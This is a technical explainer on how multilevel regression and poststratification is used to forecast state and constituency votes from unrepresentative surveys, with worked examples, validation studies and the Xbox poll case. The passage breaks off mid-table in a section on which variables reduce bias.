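# Multilevel regression and poststratification in election forecasting: how the sample and the census frame shape partisan bias

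## Why do forecasters need a model to estimate how a state will vote?

Multilevel regression with poststratification (MRP) is a statistical method for estimating how each state, district or constituency will vote from a survey that is too small, or too unlike the electorate, to give reliable results for each area on its own. Forecasters use the survey to predict how each type of voter will vote, then average those predictions in each area, weighted by how common each type is there. The method grew out of American research on state opinion, and British pollsters now use it to forecast individual parliamentary seats.

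Both countries elect their governments area by area, so a national estimate can be nearly right and still point to the wrong winner. Gelman (2021) gives the 2016 presidential election as an example in *Failure and Success in Political Polling and Election Forecasting*. The polls had Hillary Clinton on 53% of the two-party vote (votes for the two major parties only). She received 51%, but needed about 52% to win because of how her votes were distributed across the states.

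### Fifteen respondents in a state

A national poll of 1,500 people reaches about 15 in a state with 1% of the population. Even if those 15 were a random sample of the state, the 95% margin of error for a candidate near 50% would be 1.96 × √(0.25/15), or about 25 percentage points in either direction, which is wide enough to include a landslide for either party. The margin is 4.9 points with 400 respondents and 2.5 with all 1,500, because halving it takes four times as many interviews.

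Estimating the vote is harder for British constituencies, because a conventional poll of about 1,000 people averages fewer than two respondents in each of Great Britain's 632 constituencies. Even Electoral Calculus' *MRP Poll October 2026* (2026), which estimates the result in every Westminster constituency, had a sample of just over 6,600, or roughly ten per seat.

One remedy is to poll every area separately. With 400 interviews in each, the margin of error would still be nearly five points, and the polling would take 20,000 interviews for the American states or about 253,000 for the British constituencies. Another is to pool many national polls and split the respondents by state, which political scientists call disaggregation. Finding 400 people in a state that supplies 1% of respondents takes 40,000 interviews, or about 27 polls of 1,500. Academics who used disaggregation often had to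 combine ten or more years of surveys, and opinion may well have changed in that time.

A presidential campaign produces many polls, but pollsters often release only summary figures. Hundreds of polls were public in 2020, when Gelman helped build *The Economist*'s forecast, but his team worked from the summaries without the individual answers. Very large academic surveys help but don't solve the problem. *Multivariate MRP* (2025) points out that even the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, has too little data on a single state once a researcher looks at two or three questions together.

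### Who answers

More interviews would fix only part of this. They would reduce sampling error, the chance difference between a sample and the population, but Gelman ranks that as the least important source of polling error. He worries more about nonresponse, because the people who answer surveys are not a random sample of adults or of voters, and interviewing more of the same sort of people would not correct this.

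Response rates are low even in expensive surveys. AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026) describes a July 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago that recruits its panel from randomly chosen households. About 24.9% of the households it approached had joined the panel, and 29.7% of the members invited to this survey completed it, so the cumulative response rate was 7.4%. The pollsters adjusted the 1,165 interviews to match the population on age, gender, region, race and ethnicity, education and 2024 presidential vote. They reported a margin of error of 3.7 points. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 2.9 points, so the survey was about as precise as a simple random sample of 700 people.

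Opt-in online panels, whose members volunteer, are much cheaper but less accurate. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) reports the results of a common questionnaire given to 29,937 American adults in six online samples during June and July 2021. Three samples came from panels recruited at random and three from opt-in suppliers. The average absolute error of the opt-in samples was about twice as large. Pew also notes that reaching enough people in small subgroups is particularly expensive with randomly recruited panels, while a selling point of opt-in panels is the large number of respondents they can supply. A forecaster who wants some respondents in every district therefore has a strong reason to use an opt-in panel, even though its sample looks less like the electorate.

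### Cells and frames

Survey researchers correct for an unbalanced sample by sorting people into *cells*. A cell is one combination of characteristics in one area, such as Ohio women aged 30 to 44 with a degree. The *poststratification frame*, or frame, is a table of how many people in the target population fall in each cell. Forecasters usually start with census data to build it. *Poststratification* means averaging the results across cells, weighting each cell by its count in the frame instead of its share of the sample.

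A hypothetical state has only two cells, graduates and everyone else. Graduates are 70% of the sample but 40% of the population. Among respondents, the Democrat has the support of 60% of graduates and 45% of non-graduates.

- Raw estimate: 0.70 × 60 + 0.30 × 45 = 55.5%
- Poststratified estimate: 0.40 × 60 + 0.60 × 45 = 51%

The correction reduces an 11-point lead to 2 points. It can also be made by weighting respondents. *Post-Stratification* (Little, 1993) describes the basic technique, in which each respondent's weight is their cell's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Here a graduate counts as 0.57 of a person and a non-graduate as 2. The weighted estimate is less precise because it depends heavily on the smaller group in the sample. By the usual approximation, 1,000 interviews with these weights are about as precise as 700 with equal weights.

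For any number of cells, *Bounding MrP* (2026) writes the calculation as

$$\theta_g = \sum_{c} \pi_c \, y_c$$

where θ<sub>g</sub> is the estimate for area *g*, π<sub>c</sub> is the share of that area's population in cell *c*, and y<sub>c</sub> is the average vote in the cell. In plain poststratification, y<sub>c</sub> is just the average among the respondents there.

Averaging the responses in each cell stops working as the number of cells grows. Gelman counts four age groups, two sexes, four ethnic categories, five levels of education and 50 states, which makes 8,000 cells. A set of polls with 20,000 respondents has 2.5 people per cell on average, and many cells have two or fewer. An empty cell has no average to include in the state estimate. MRP uses a multilevel model to predict each cell's vote partly from similar cells.

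*Raking* is a common alternative. The pollster adjusts the weights to match the population total for one characteristic, then for the next, and repeats this until all the totals match. Raking requires only the totals, such as 40% graduates and 50% people under 45, while MRP requires the full joint table for each area, including the number of graduates under 45.

Sometimes the difference matters. Suppose that half of each education group in the sample is under 45, and that age divides the graduates politically but not the others:

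| Cell | Democratic support | Share after raking | True share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Graduates under 45 | 70% | 20% | 25% |
| Graduates 45 and over | 50% | 20% | 15% |
| Others under 45 | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| Others 45 and over | 45% | 30% | 35% |
| **Democratic estimate** | | **51%** | **52%** |

Both columns of shares have 40% graduates and 50% people under 45, so matching those totals isn't enough to choose between them. Raking gives the wrong estimate here because the age gap in the vote differs between the two education groups. If the gap were the same in both, the two estimates would agree.

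All of these corrections assume that, within a cell, people who answer the poll vote like those who do not. If the non-graduates who answered in the two-cell state are 45% Democratic but non-graduates as a whole are 42%, the true result is 49.2%, a narrow Democratic defeat. The poststratified estimate of 51% is then 1.8 points too high, though still far better than the raw 55.5%. A more exact count of graduates would not remove the remaining error. Gelman suspects a similar problem in 2020, when even surveys that had adjusted for demographics and partisanship were off by about 2 points on average.

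The frame must also describe the target electorate, which for a forecast is normally the people who will actually vote. Nobody has a list of them while the poll is in the field. Errors in the frame are easy to miss. The polling analyst Morris (2026) points out in *Accurate Local-Level Estimation of U.S. Public Opinion* that a wrong frame shifts every estimate without affecting the usual checks of fit, whereas a badly fitting model gives some sign of the problem.

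### Random error, partisan bias and attenuation

A set of state forecasts can be wrong in several ways, and the average size of the errors is not enough to tell which. The table below has five invented states. The figures are the Democratic two-party share, which is Democratic votes divided by the sum of Democratic and Republican votes.

| State | Result | Random error | Partisan bias | Attenuation |
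|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 35 | 38 | 38 | 38.0 |
| B | 42 | 39 | 45 | 43.6 |
| C | 49 | 48 | 52 | 49.2 |
| D | 58 | 60 | 61 | 56.4 |
| E | 66 | 65 | 69 | 62.8 |
| **Average signed error** | | **0** | **+3** | **0** |
| **Average absolute error** | | **2.0** | **3.0** | **1.9** |

Error here means the estimate minus the result, so a positive number means the forecast overstated support for the Democrats. *Random error* scatters the estimates on both sides of the results with no pattern. *Partisan bias* is the average signed error across areas, and in the table it is 3 points in the Democrats' favour. *Attenuation* means the estimates are too close together, so they overstate a party's support where it is weak and understate it where it is strong. In the attenuated column, every state is a fifth of the way closer to 50.

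State A has the same estimate, 38, in all three columns, so nobody could tell from that state alone what had gone wrong. The attenuated and random columns also have almost the same average absolute error, and neither has any partisan bias, but a forecaster would need to correct them in quite different ways. Only the biased column has the wrong winner, in state C.

In this report, "partisan bias" refers only to errors in estimating votes. Political scientists also use the term when an electoral system turns the same number of votes into more seats for one party than for the other.

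The direction of the partisan bias can change from one election to the next. In 2020 *The Economist*'s forecast gave Joe Biden 54% of the two-party vote in both Michigan and Wisconsin, and he won 51% in each, an error of +3. In the 2026 midterms, polls underestimated the Democrats instead. National polls in the last three weeks had them ahead by about 9 points in the vote for the House of Representatives, but ten days after the election the count was heading for a lead of about 14 (Morris 2026, *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*). The error was about −5 on the lead but roughly −2.5 on the Democratic share, because a point that moves from one party to the other changes the lead by two. Rothschild (2026), in the Axios report *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*, noted that the polls had pointed to a large Democratic win but underestimated its size. These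 were ordinary polls and not MRP estimates, but the possible causes are the same. Morris attributes most of the error to pollsters' models of who would turn out. He thinks most of the better samples were politically representative, and that the bias arose when pollsters decided which respondents to count as voters.

### From state opinion to seat forecasts

Until the end of the twentieth century, political scientists mostly estimated state opinion by disaggregating national surveys (Caughey and Warshaw 2019). Gelman and Little (1997), in *Postratification into many categories using hierarchical logistic regression*, combined a multilevel model with poststratification (MRP) and compared the estimates from a set of American pre-election polls with the state results. Park, Gelman and Bafumi (2004), in *Bayesian Multilevel Estimation with Poststratification*, tested the approach on polls from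 1988 and 1992, and it did better than the models then in common use. They expected it to be useful mainly for measuring state opinion on issues rather than for forecasting elections. Lax and Phillips (2009), in *How Should We Estimate Public Opinion in The States?*, made the first systematic comparison with disaggregation, using more than 100 surveys on gay rights and data from the 1988 presidential election. Caughey and Warshaw conclude from this work that MRP predicts held-back data better than disaggregation does and performs well on samples of a few thousand. Forecasting with MRP took hold in Britain, where online panels had made large samples cheap. A week before the 2017 general election, the polling company YouGov published an MRP forecast of a hung parliament, while every conventional poll pointed to a clear Conservative majority. Its central estimate was 302 Conservative seats,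 and the party won 318, short of a majority, according to The Conversation. YouGov's 2019 model correctly predicted a Conservative majority but underestimated its size, and early in the 2024 campaign four competing models put Labour anywhere from 382 to 487 seats. Such forecasts are now routine but still disagree. In the autumn of 2026, YouGov projected 241 seats for Labour and More in Common (2026) projected 250, both well short of a majority, while Electoral Calculus had the party winning comfortably with 353.

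## How does MRP turn one national survey into an estimate for every state?

MRP uses a regression to predict the vote in every cell, then averages those predictions in each area. Seat projections made with these same two steps can differ by more than a hundred seats.

### The regression

Take a race between a Democrat and a Republican, and let $y_i$ equal 1 if respondent *i* supports the Democrat and 0 if they support the Republican. A basic model is

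$$\Pr(y_i = 1) = \text{logit}^{-1}\left(\beta_0 + \alpha^{\text{age}}_{a[i]} + \alpha^{\text{sex}}_{g[i]} + \alpha^{\text{race}}_{r[i]} + \alpha^{\text{edu}}_{e[i]} + \alpha^{\text{state}}_{s[i]}\right)$$

The terms in the large brackets add up to a score for the respondent. The intercept β<sub>0</sub> is the starting point, and each α moves the score up or down for one characteristic. The small square brackets indicate the respondent's group. If respondent 7 belongs to the third age group, then *a*[7] = 3 and the model adds the effect for that group.

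A score can be any number, but a probability has to lie between 0 and 1. The inverse logit function, logit<sup>−1</sup>(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>), converts the score to a probability. A score of 0 becomes 50% and a score of 0.4 becomes 60%. Adding 0.4 raises the probability less in a lopsided group, where going from 2 to 2.4 moves it only from 88% to 92%.

An ordinary logistic regression would estimate each state's effect separately, so a handful of unusual respondents in Wyoming could produce an absurd one. A multilevel regression gives the effects distributions of their own:

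$$\alpha^{\text{age}}_a \sim N(0,\ \sigma^2_{\text{age}})$$

$$\alpha^{\text{state}}_s \sim N\left(\alpha^{\text{region}}_{m[s]} + \beta^{\text{vote}} x_s,\ \sigma^2_{\text{state}}\right)$$

$$\alpha^{\text{region}}_m \sim N(0,\ \sigma^2_{\text{region}})$$

Here *N* is a normal distribution with the given mean and variance. The effects for sex, race and education have the same form as those for age. If age groups vote similarly, the software estimates a small σ<sub>age</sub> and keeps all the age effects close to zero.

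The second line starts each state effect from a prediction based on the state's past vote and region, rather than from zero. Here *x*<sub>s</sub> is the Democratic share in state *s* at the last presidential election, measured from 50%, and β<sup>vote</sup> is the strength of its relationship with the current vote. The region effect covers what states in the same region, such as the South, have in common beyond their past vote. The model therefore has a prediction for a state before it uses any respondents from there, and σ<sub>state</sub> is how far states typically fall from their predictions.

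Researchers often add other area-level predictors. Buttice and Highton's *How Does Multilevel Regression and Poststratification Perform with Conventional National Surveys?* (2013) uses each state's presidential vote and its percentage of evangelical Protestants and Mormons. Warshaw and Rodden's *How Should We Measure District-Level Public Opinion?* (2010), a working version of their 2012 article, adds another layer for congressional districts. It predicts each district's effect from its income, urban population, military veterans and same-sex couples, and from the effect of its state. It leaves out past election results because other researchers might use the estimates to explain elections, and would then be using votes to predict votes. Forecasters don't have this problem, so they can include the last result, which is usually the best area-level predictor.

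### From cells to states

The second step is ordinary poststratification, with the model's prediction *p*<sub>c</sub> in place of the respondents' average. If cell *c* has *N*<sub>c</sub> people, the estimate for state *s* is

$$\hat{\theta}_s = \frac{\sum_{c \in s} N_c \, p_c}{\sum_{c \in s} N_c}$$

Suppose a state with three million adults gave the Democrat 45% last time. To keep the table short, the model includes only sex and education. The intercept is 0, and the effects are +0.1 for women, −0.1 for men, +0.3 for graduates and −0.2 for others. With β<sup>vote</sup> = 3 and a region effect of −0.05, the predicted state effect is 3 × (−0.05) − 0.05 = −0.20. The state's respondents are a little more Democratic than this predicts, which raises the fitted effect to −0.15.

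| Cell | Score | Predicted Democratic share | Adults |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Women with a degree | 0.25 | 56.2% | 600,000 |
| Women without a degree | −0.25 | 43.8% | 950,000 |
| Men with a degree | 0.05 | 51.2% | 500,000 |
| Men without a degree | −0.45 | 38.9% | 950,000 |
| **State estimate** | | **46.0%** | **3,000,000** |

If the survey had no respondents in the state, the score would use −0.20 and the estimate would be 44.8%, so the local interviews moved the estimate by 1.2 points. The number of respondents in each cell matters only in the regression, which estimates effects more precisely for groups with more respondents.

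The textbook chapter *Multilevel regression with post-stratification* demonstrates MRP on a simulated population of one million, half of whom prefer tea to coffee. Its sample of 1,000 has far too many older and English people, who like tea more, and 70% of the sample prefers tea. The MRP estimate is 51%. The model also improves estimates for individual cells. The sample included only 21 young Americans, three of whom (14%) preferred tea. The model predicts 6.6% for that cell, and the true figure is 4.5%. The prediction is closer than the raw average because the model also uses the other respondents' answers, in which being young and being American are each associated with preferring coffee.

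This is a friendly test, because the chance of entering the sample depended only on age and nationality, which are both in the model.

With more than two parties, each voter needs a score for every possible answer instead of a single score. The multinomial regression in *Multivariate MRP* calculates the probability of each answer by dividing the exponential of its score by the sum of the exponentials for all the answers, so the probabilities add up to 100%. The averaging step is the same as with two parties.

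### How much a state's own respondents count

Partial pooling produces an estimate that is a compromise between the state's raw average and the model's prediction. The logistic model has no simple formula for this estimate, but a normal approximation does.

Let θ be the true Democratic share in a state. The *n* respondents there average ȳ, which varies around θ with variance σ²/*n*. The model predicts μ from the other information, and true state shares vary around such predictions with variance τ². The most probable θ is the one that minimises

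$$\frac{(\bar{y} - \theta)^2}{\sigma^2/n} + \frac{(\theta - \mu)^2}{\tau^2}$$

Each squared distance counts for more when its variance is small. Setting the derivative to zero gives *n*(ȳ − θ)/σ² = (θ − μ)/τ², and solving for θ gives

$$\hat{\theta} = w\,\bar{y} + (1 - w)\,\mu, \qquad w = \frac{n}{n + \sigma^2/\tau^2}$$

Suppose 60% of a state's respondents support the Democrat and the model predicts 48%. The standard deviation between individuals, σ, is 0.5, the value for a yes-or-no question that splits people about evenly, and the standard deviation between states, τ, is 0.05. The state's own sample and the model's prediction count equally when the sample has σ²/τ² = 0.25/0.0025 = 100 respondents, which gives an estimate of 54%.

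| Respondents in the state | Weight on their average | Estimate | Standard error of their average | Standard deviation of the pooled estimate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0% | 48.0% | – | 5.0 points |
| 25 | 20% | 50.4% | 10.0 points | 4.5 points |
| 100 | 50% | 54.0% | 5.0 points | 3.5 points |
| 400 | 80% | 57.6% | 2.5 points | 2.2 points |

With 25 respondents, the state's 60% moves the estimate only 2.4 points. An average of 25 people has a standard error of 10 points, so a 12-point gap from the prediction isn't strong evidence that the prediction is wrong. With 400 respondents, the same gap is strong evidence, and the estimate moves most of the way to 60%.

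The software estimates τ from how far states depart from their predictions, so the forecaster doesn't choose it. If past vote predicted the states very well and τ were 0.02, the ratio would be 625 and 25 respondents would get a weight of 4%. If τ were 0.10, the same 25 respondents would get 50%.

The full model does the same thing on the scale of the scores, except that the regression compares a state's respondents with its predictions for people of their age, sex, race and education, not with the state as a whole. A sample that is 60% Democratic because it is full of young graduates would not count as evidence that the state is unusual.

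With these weights, an area's own respondents typically contribute little to its estimate. Fifteen respondents in a state would get a weight of 13%, and ten in a British constituency would get 9% if the standard deviations were the same. The rest of the estimate comes from the area-level predictors and from respondents elsewhere. When those predictors are weak, pooling also reduces the estimated differences between areas.

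### Posterior draws and seat counts

Many sets of coefficients will fit the same survey about equally well. Bayesian software therefore returns thousands of plausible sets, called posterior draws. In *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors*, Gao, Kennedy and colleagues (2019) ran four chains of 2,000 steps and discarded the first half of each, which left 4,000 draws.

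Each draw is a complete version of the model, with its own intercept, age effects and state effects. For each of the 4,000 draws, the forecaster predicts every cell and averages the cells within each state, which gives 4,000 estimates per state. Morris takes their median as the point estimate and uses their quantiles as the ends of the interval.

The order matters because cells share coefficients. If the graduate effect is too high in one draw, that draw overstates Democratic support in every graduate cell. Suppose a state has 100 equally large cells and each prediction has a standard deviation of 5 points. The state estimate would have a standard deviation of 0.5 points if the errors were independent, because they would mostly cancel, and 5 points if the errors were identical. Averaging the cells within each draw preserves whatever correlation the errors have in the model. Some applications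 skip the draws. For simplicity, Warshaw and Rodden used only the average coefficients, so they had no uncertainty to report for their district estimates.

States and seats share coefficients too, which is why a seat count should come from whole draws. Here are five draws for one party in three invented seats:

| Draw | Seat A | Seat B | Seat C | Seats won |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 55 | 55 | 57 | 3 |
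| 2 | 52 | 55 | 56 | 3 |
| 3 | 51 | 53 | 54 | 3 |
| 4 | 49 | 49 | 52 | 1 |
| 5 | 48 | 48 | 51 | 1 |
| **Average** | **51** | **52** | **54** | **2.2** |

The point estimates are all above 50, so counting them gives the party three seats, but the average over the draws is 2.2. The count is higher because it treats every narrow lead as a certain win, and a party with many narrow leads will probably lose some of them.

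Adding up the party's chance in each seat (60%, 60% and 100%) also gives 2.2, so the separate chances are enough to calculate the average. Calculating the chance of a majority requires the whole draws, because only they show that the party either wins both seats A and B or loses both. It wins at least two seats in three of the five draws, or 60%. Treating seats A and B as independent would give 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%.

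The draws represent only the kinds of error the model includes. If Democrats in every cell were more willing than other voters to answer the poll, all 4,000 draws would be too Democratic, and the interval would not widen to reflect that error.

### Structured priors, interactions and machine learning

The basic regression is a fairly crude description of voters, and statisticians have changed it in several ways. Structured priors change how groups share information. A prior is the distribution assumed for an effect before the data come in, such as the *N*(0, σ²<sub>age</sub>) above. That prior treats the age groups as unordered, so a thin sample of people in their seventies gets pulled toward the average of all ages, when people in their sixties would be a better guide. Gao and colleagues replace it with

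$$\alpha^{\text{age}}_j \sim N\left(\rho\,\alpha^{\text{age}}_{j-1},\ \sigma^2_{\text{age}}\right)$$

so that each age group starts from its younger neighbour. The model estimates ρ, the strength of the link. In a second version, a random walk, ρ is fixed at 1.

Gao and colleagues simulated a population with 12 age groups and varied the share of older people in the sample from 5% to 82%, running each set-up 200 times. The random walk prior usually reduced the bias within age groups by a few points. In samples of 100 with far too many older people, it cut the bias for the middle-aged by close to 10 points. The reduction was smaller in larger samples. They also applied the idea to geography, linking neighbouring areas of Massachusetts in a simulation that drew too many or too few people from around Boston. Bias fell in almost all 52 areas. When they simulated opinions with no spatial pattern,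 the new prior did not make the estimates worse.

Much of this may not carry over to election forecasts. Structured priors barely changed the estimate for the whole population in most of the simulations, or when Gao and colleagues analysed 24,387 answers about same-sex marriage from a 2008 telephone survey. They saw no significant difference between the priors with only three or six age groups, and many election models have four. Structured priors seem most useful to a forecaster for characteristics divided into many groups, or for small areas whose neighbours vote alike.

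Interactions address a different weakness. The basic model adds the same age effect to the score of every respondent in an age group, whatever their education. In the four-cell state where raking went wrong, age divided graduates and made no difference among the rest. This regression would fit one compromise age gap to both, even with a perfect census table. The remedy is an extra effect for each combination:

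$$\alpha^{\text{age×edu}}_{a,e} \sim N(0,\ \sigma^2_{\text{age×edu}})$$

Ghitza and Gelman (2013) developed MRP with many such terms, which they called deep interactions. *Voting patterns in 2016* (Trangucci, Ali and colleagues, 2018) followed their method with data from 56,946 YouGov respondents from the last two weeks of the 2016 campaign. The six characteristics in its model (state, ethnicity, gender, marital status, age and education) have 24,000 possible combinations, with an average of 2.4 respondents for each. The model has 250 effects for combinations of state and education, 200 each for state and age and for state and ethnicity, and further terms that combine three characteristics.

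Without pooling, that many effects would mostly fit noise. With pooling, each family of interactions has its own σ. If the data show little sign of a pattern, the software estimates a small σ, which shrinks the whole family toward zero. Some patterns remained after this shrinkage. Among voters under 45, the gender gap was smallest for college graduates, while among older voters it was smallest for people with a high school education. A model with separate age, gender and education effects could not easily produce this pattern. Trangucci and colleagues also adjusted their cells to match the actual state results, so their work describes the 2016 vote rather than testing a forecast.

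Interactions between variables may matter more for describing groups than for estimating areas. When Warshaw and Rodden let the effects of race and education vary between states or regions, the fit hardly improved. If a model overestimates support among young graduates and underestimates it among older ones, the errors can largely cancel when the forecaster combines the groups into a district estimate, though less so where one of those groups is unusually common.

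Machine learning methods replace the regression altogether. Tree-based models, for example, repeatedly split the respondents into groups with different voting patterns, so they can find interactions that nobody specified. Poststratification stays the same because it needs only a prediction for each cell. Gao and colleagues accept such replacements as long as the method restrains its estimates for small groups in some way, but they note that it is harder to see how a tree-based model shares information between, say, adjacent age groups.

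A newer, more flexible method isn't necessarily more accurate. Morris compared a random forest, which averages many decision trees, with a multilevel regression for predicting party identification in each cell. In a test on the 2024 election, switching from the forest to the regression cut the average signed error in competitive states from 1.45 points in the Democrats' favour to 0.74. The comparison covered only one component of his forecasting system.

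### Tests on large surveys

Most tests of MRP start with a survey so large that its state averages are reliable on their own. Researchers treat those averages as the truth, draw a much smaller sample from the same survey, run MRP on it and check how close the estimates come to the averages.

Lax and Phillips tested estimates of support for same-sex marriage and the presidential vote, using samples the size of an ordinary national poll. They concluded that about 1,400 respondents could give respectable state estimates, and that MRP did almost as well with small samples as with large ones, whereas disaggregation got much worse as the samples shrank.

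Warshaw and Rodden did the same for smaller areas and more questions. They combined three surveys with more than 100,000 respondents and chose six issues, including abortion, the minimum wage and stem cell research. In each of 500 runs, they set aside about three quarters of the answers as a baseline for true opinion and drew samples from the rest. On same-sex marriage, MRP with 2,500 respondents had a smaller average error in congressional districts than disaggregation with 30,000. MRP was closer to the baseline in 81% of individual district comparisons at the smallest sample size and in 57% at the largest. Its estimates had a correlation with the baseline of at least 0.75 at every sample size, and at least 0.65 for the much smaller state senate districts.

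They also tested parts of the model separately. With samples of 5,000, a model using only demographics generally gave better estimates than disaggregation, but the substantial gains came from area-level predictors such as income and religion. A model with those predictors and no individual demographics did almost as well as the full model on most issues. This fits the pooling formula, which takes nearly all of the estimate for a district with a dozen respondents from the model's prediction.

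Neither study covered many questions, and Buttice and Highton suspected that the favourable results depended on which ones the researchers had picked. They found 89 policy questions that large academic surveys had asked at least 25,000 people. For each question, they drew 200 samples of 1,500 people and ran the same MRP model on every sample. The average correlation between the estimates and the true state values ranged from 0.09 for the worst question to 0.91 for the best, with a median of 0.56. The average correlation was below 0.5 for 33 of the 89 questions.

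Thirteen of the questions concerned abortion, gay rights or stem cells, the kind of cultural issue on which MRP had already done well. They averaged 0.81, against 0.51 for the others. State-level predictors explained 63% of the true variation between states on these questions and 31% on the rest. The states also differed more on the cultural issues. For a question near 50% support, Buttice and Highton's figures imply a standard deviation between states of about 8 points on those issues and 5 on the others. How well age, sex, race and education predicted individual answers made little difference.

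Strong predictors and large differences between states tend to occur together, so Buttice and Highton used simulated populations to separate them. They drew 500 samples of 1,500 under each combination, and the average correlations were:

| | Weak state predictors (explain 5% of state variation) | Strong state predictors (explain 82%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| **States differ little (standard deviation about 2 points)** | 0.17 | 0.66 |
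| **States differ a lot (about 10 points)** | 0.61 | 0.87 |

The intervals were less reliable than the estimates. Buttice and Highton calculated 90% intervals by resampling. Even in the best of the four conditions, the intervals contained the true value only 79% of the time, and coverage was close to 90% in only 28% of states.

Disaggregation usually did even worse on the questions where MRP did badly, so MRP's failures are not a reason to go back to it. Raising the sample to 3,000 made hardly any difference, but 10,000 respondents lifted the average correlation from 0.58 to 0.75. Researchers using MRP can't reliably tell from a single ordinary poll how strong the state-level predictors are, so they have to argue for them on other grounds.

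A general election forecast has an advantage over estimates for most of those 89 questions because states differ a great deal in how they vote, and the last result usually predicts the next one well. The advantage would be smaller in a primary, or for a new party with no earlier result.

However, correlations measure only whether the estimates put the states in the right order with the right relative spacing, which leaves out much of what a forecaster needs. The biased and the attenuated forecasts for the five invented states would both have a correlation of 1.

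Measuring the errors in percentage points solves that problem only if the "true" state values are accurate. In these tests, those values come from the same large survey as the sample. Suppose Democrats were more likely to answer that survey, so it overstates their support by 3 points in every state. A state where their support is really 50% then has a "true" value of 53%. MRP on a subsample also gives about 53%, so the test doesn't detect the 3-point error. Buttice and Highton also built their population counts from the large survey, so their test could not detect errors in a census frame or in turnout assumptions either.

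One defense of treating the survey as the population is that the measured strength of the state predictors already reflects any oddities in the state samples. If the 95 Vermonters in a survey of 30,000 were unusual, for example, Vermont's past vote would predict their answers poorly. This works for oddities in particular states, but a lean shared by every state's sample would leave the relationship between past vote and opinion just as strong.

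Warshaw and Rodden also checked their estimates against real votes, which are a better test. They used five states that had voted on constitutional amendments against same-sex marriage and had results that could be matched to districts. MRP estimates from about 17,000 survey answers missed the result by an average of 5.6 points in congressional districts and 6.6 in state senate districts, compared with 6.8 and 10.2 for disaggregation. Some of the error may come from who turned out or from the wording, since the survey asked about laws permitting same-sex marriage and not about the amendments themselves. These are absolute errors, so they do not show whether the survey leaned the same way in every district.

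## How unrepresentative can the sample be, and which variables repair it?

A sample can look almost nothing like the electorate and still give a good national estimate if it is large and the forecaster knows enough about the people in it. The standard example is a poll of Xbox users before the 2012 US presidential election, which Wang, Rothschild and colleagues describe in *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*.

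### The Xbox poll

The poll ran on the Xbox Live gaming platform for the last 45 days of the campaign. Users found it on the home page, without an invitation, and could answer once a day. Each day's questions included one on how they would vote. Before their first poll, they gave their sex, race, age, education, state, party identification (the party they consider their own), ideology and 2008 vote. Wang and colleagues collected 750,148 interviews from 345,858 people, more than 30,000 of whom answered at least five times.

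Men were 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, according to the 2012 exit poll. People aged 18 to 29 were 65% of the sample and 19% of the electorate. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Romney. Wang and colleagues compare this with the 1936 *Literary Digest* poll, which pointed to a landslide against Franklin Roosevelt, who won all but two states. The magazine had received more than two million replies, largely from car owners, telephone owners and its own subscribers.

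To correct the sample, they divided voters into cells by eight characteristics:

| Characteristic | Categories |
|---|---:|
| Sex | 2 |
| Race | 4 |
| Age | 4 |
| Education | 4 |
| State (including the District of Columbia) | 51 |
| Party identification | 3 |
| Ideology | 3 |
| 2008 vote | 3 |
| **Cells (all combinations)** | **176,256** |

One multilevel regression predicted whether a person in each cell supported either major candidate, and another predicted whether that candidate was Obama. Both included the state's 2008 result and a partially pooled effect for each characteristic, but no interactions. The frame came from exit polls of 101,638 voters in 2008 because the Current Population Survey, the government survey usually used to build a frame, lacks party identification. Exit polls from 2012 would have described the electorate better, but a forecaster would not have had them in time.

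On the day before the election, the adjusted estimate of Obama's two-party share was 0.6 points from the result. The average absolute error across the 50 states and the District of Columbia was 2.5 points, and the median was 1.8. Some of that accuracy comes from the states' 2008 results, which the model included. Wang and colleagues did the analysis after the election, using only information available beforehand, but they already knew the result when they published their choice of variables and frame.

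The estimates for groups of voters show where the model was weaker. It put Obama's support 7 points higher than the 2012 exit poll did among white moderates and 5 points higher among white independents, but it was within about a point for white Democrats and white Republicans. Party identification predicts partisans' votes very well but is much less informative about other voters. Among the 30 largest groups defined by two characteristics, the model's estimate was above the exit poll's in 20 and below it in six. It was about 3 points higher for both white men and white women, who together were a large majority of voters, so the small national error probably results partly from offsetting errors. Some of these gaps may be errors in the exit poll, which is itself a survey.

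### What a poll of 1,000 would lack

A poll of 1,000 people with the same make-up as the Xbox sample would include about 70 women. Weighting it to the right balance of men and women would leave it about as precise as a simple random sample of 235. Correcting the share of people under 30 as well would reduce that to about 120, with a margin of error of 9 points, assuming age and sex are unrelated. The same weights would leave the full Xbox sample about as precise as a random sample of 42,000. MRP makes better use of a small sample than these weights do, but its estimates of how women vote still depend on the women in the sample.

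Gelman, Goel and colleagues likewise note in *The Mythical Swing Voter* that skews this large would be difficult to correct with a sample of about 1,000. Their subset of 83,283 Xbox users still included more than 5,000 women, around ten times as many as an ordinary telephone poll of 1,000.

The Xbox poll also recorded every respondent's party, ideology and past vote. Over the whole 45 days, adjusting for demographics alone gave Obama average support only about one point higher than adjusting for demographics and politics together. Sex, age and the other demographic variables therefore accounted for most of the correction that removed the false Romney landslide. The political variables were far more important for tracking changes during the campaign.

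Ordinary raking also partly corrected the Xbox sample. A later chapter by Gelman, Goel and colleagues, *High-Frequency Polling with Non-Representative Data*, raked the answers to age, sex, race, education, party identification and 2008 vote. The landslide disappeared, but the raked estimates were consistently several points too favourable to Obama. MRP did better, though this isn't a clean comparison of the two methods, because the raking left out ideology and state.

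### When a variable reduces bias

Suppose a variable divides voters into two groups. The first group is a share *p* of the electorate and a share *q* of the sample, and the Democrat has the support of *y*<sub>1</sub> in the first group and *y*<sub>0</sub> in the second. If respondents vote like the rest of their group, the error from ignoring the variable is the sample average minus the true average:

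$$[q y_1 + (1-q) y_0] - [p y_1 + (1-p) y_0] = (q-p)(y_1-y_0)$$

The error is zero if the groups answer at the same rate, because then *q* = *p*, or if they vote the same way. A variable can therefore remove bias only if it predicts both who answers and how people vote. The first row below uses the Xbox figures for sex and assumes a gender gap of 10 points. The other rows use invented numbers.

| First group | Share of sample | Share of electorate | Democratic support, first group minus the other | Error if ignored |
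|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
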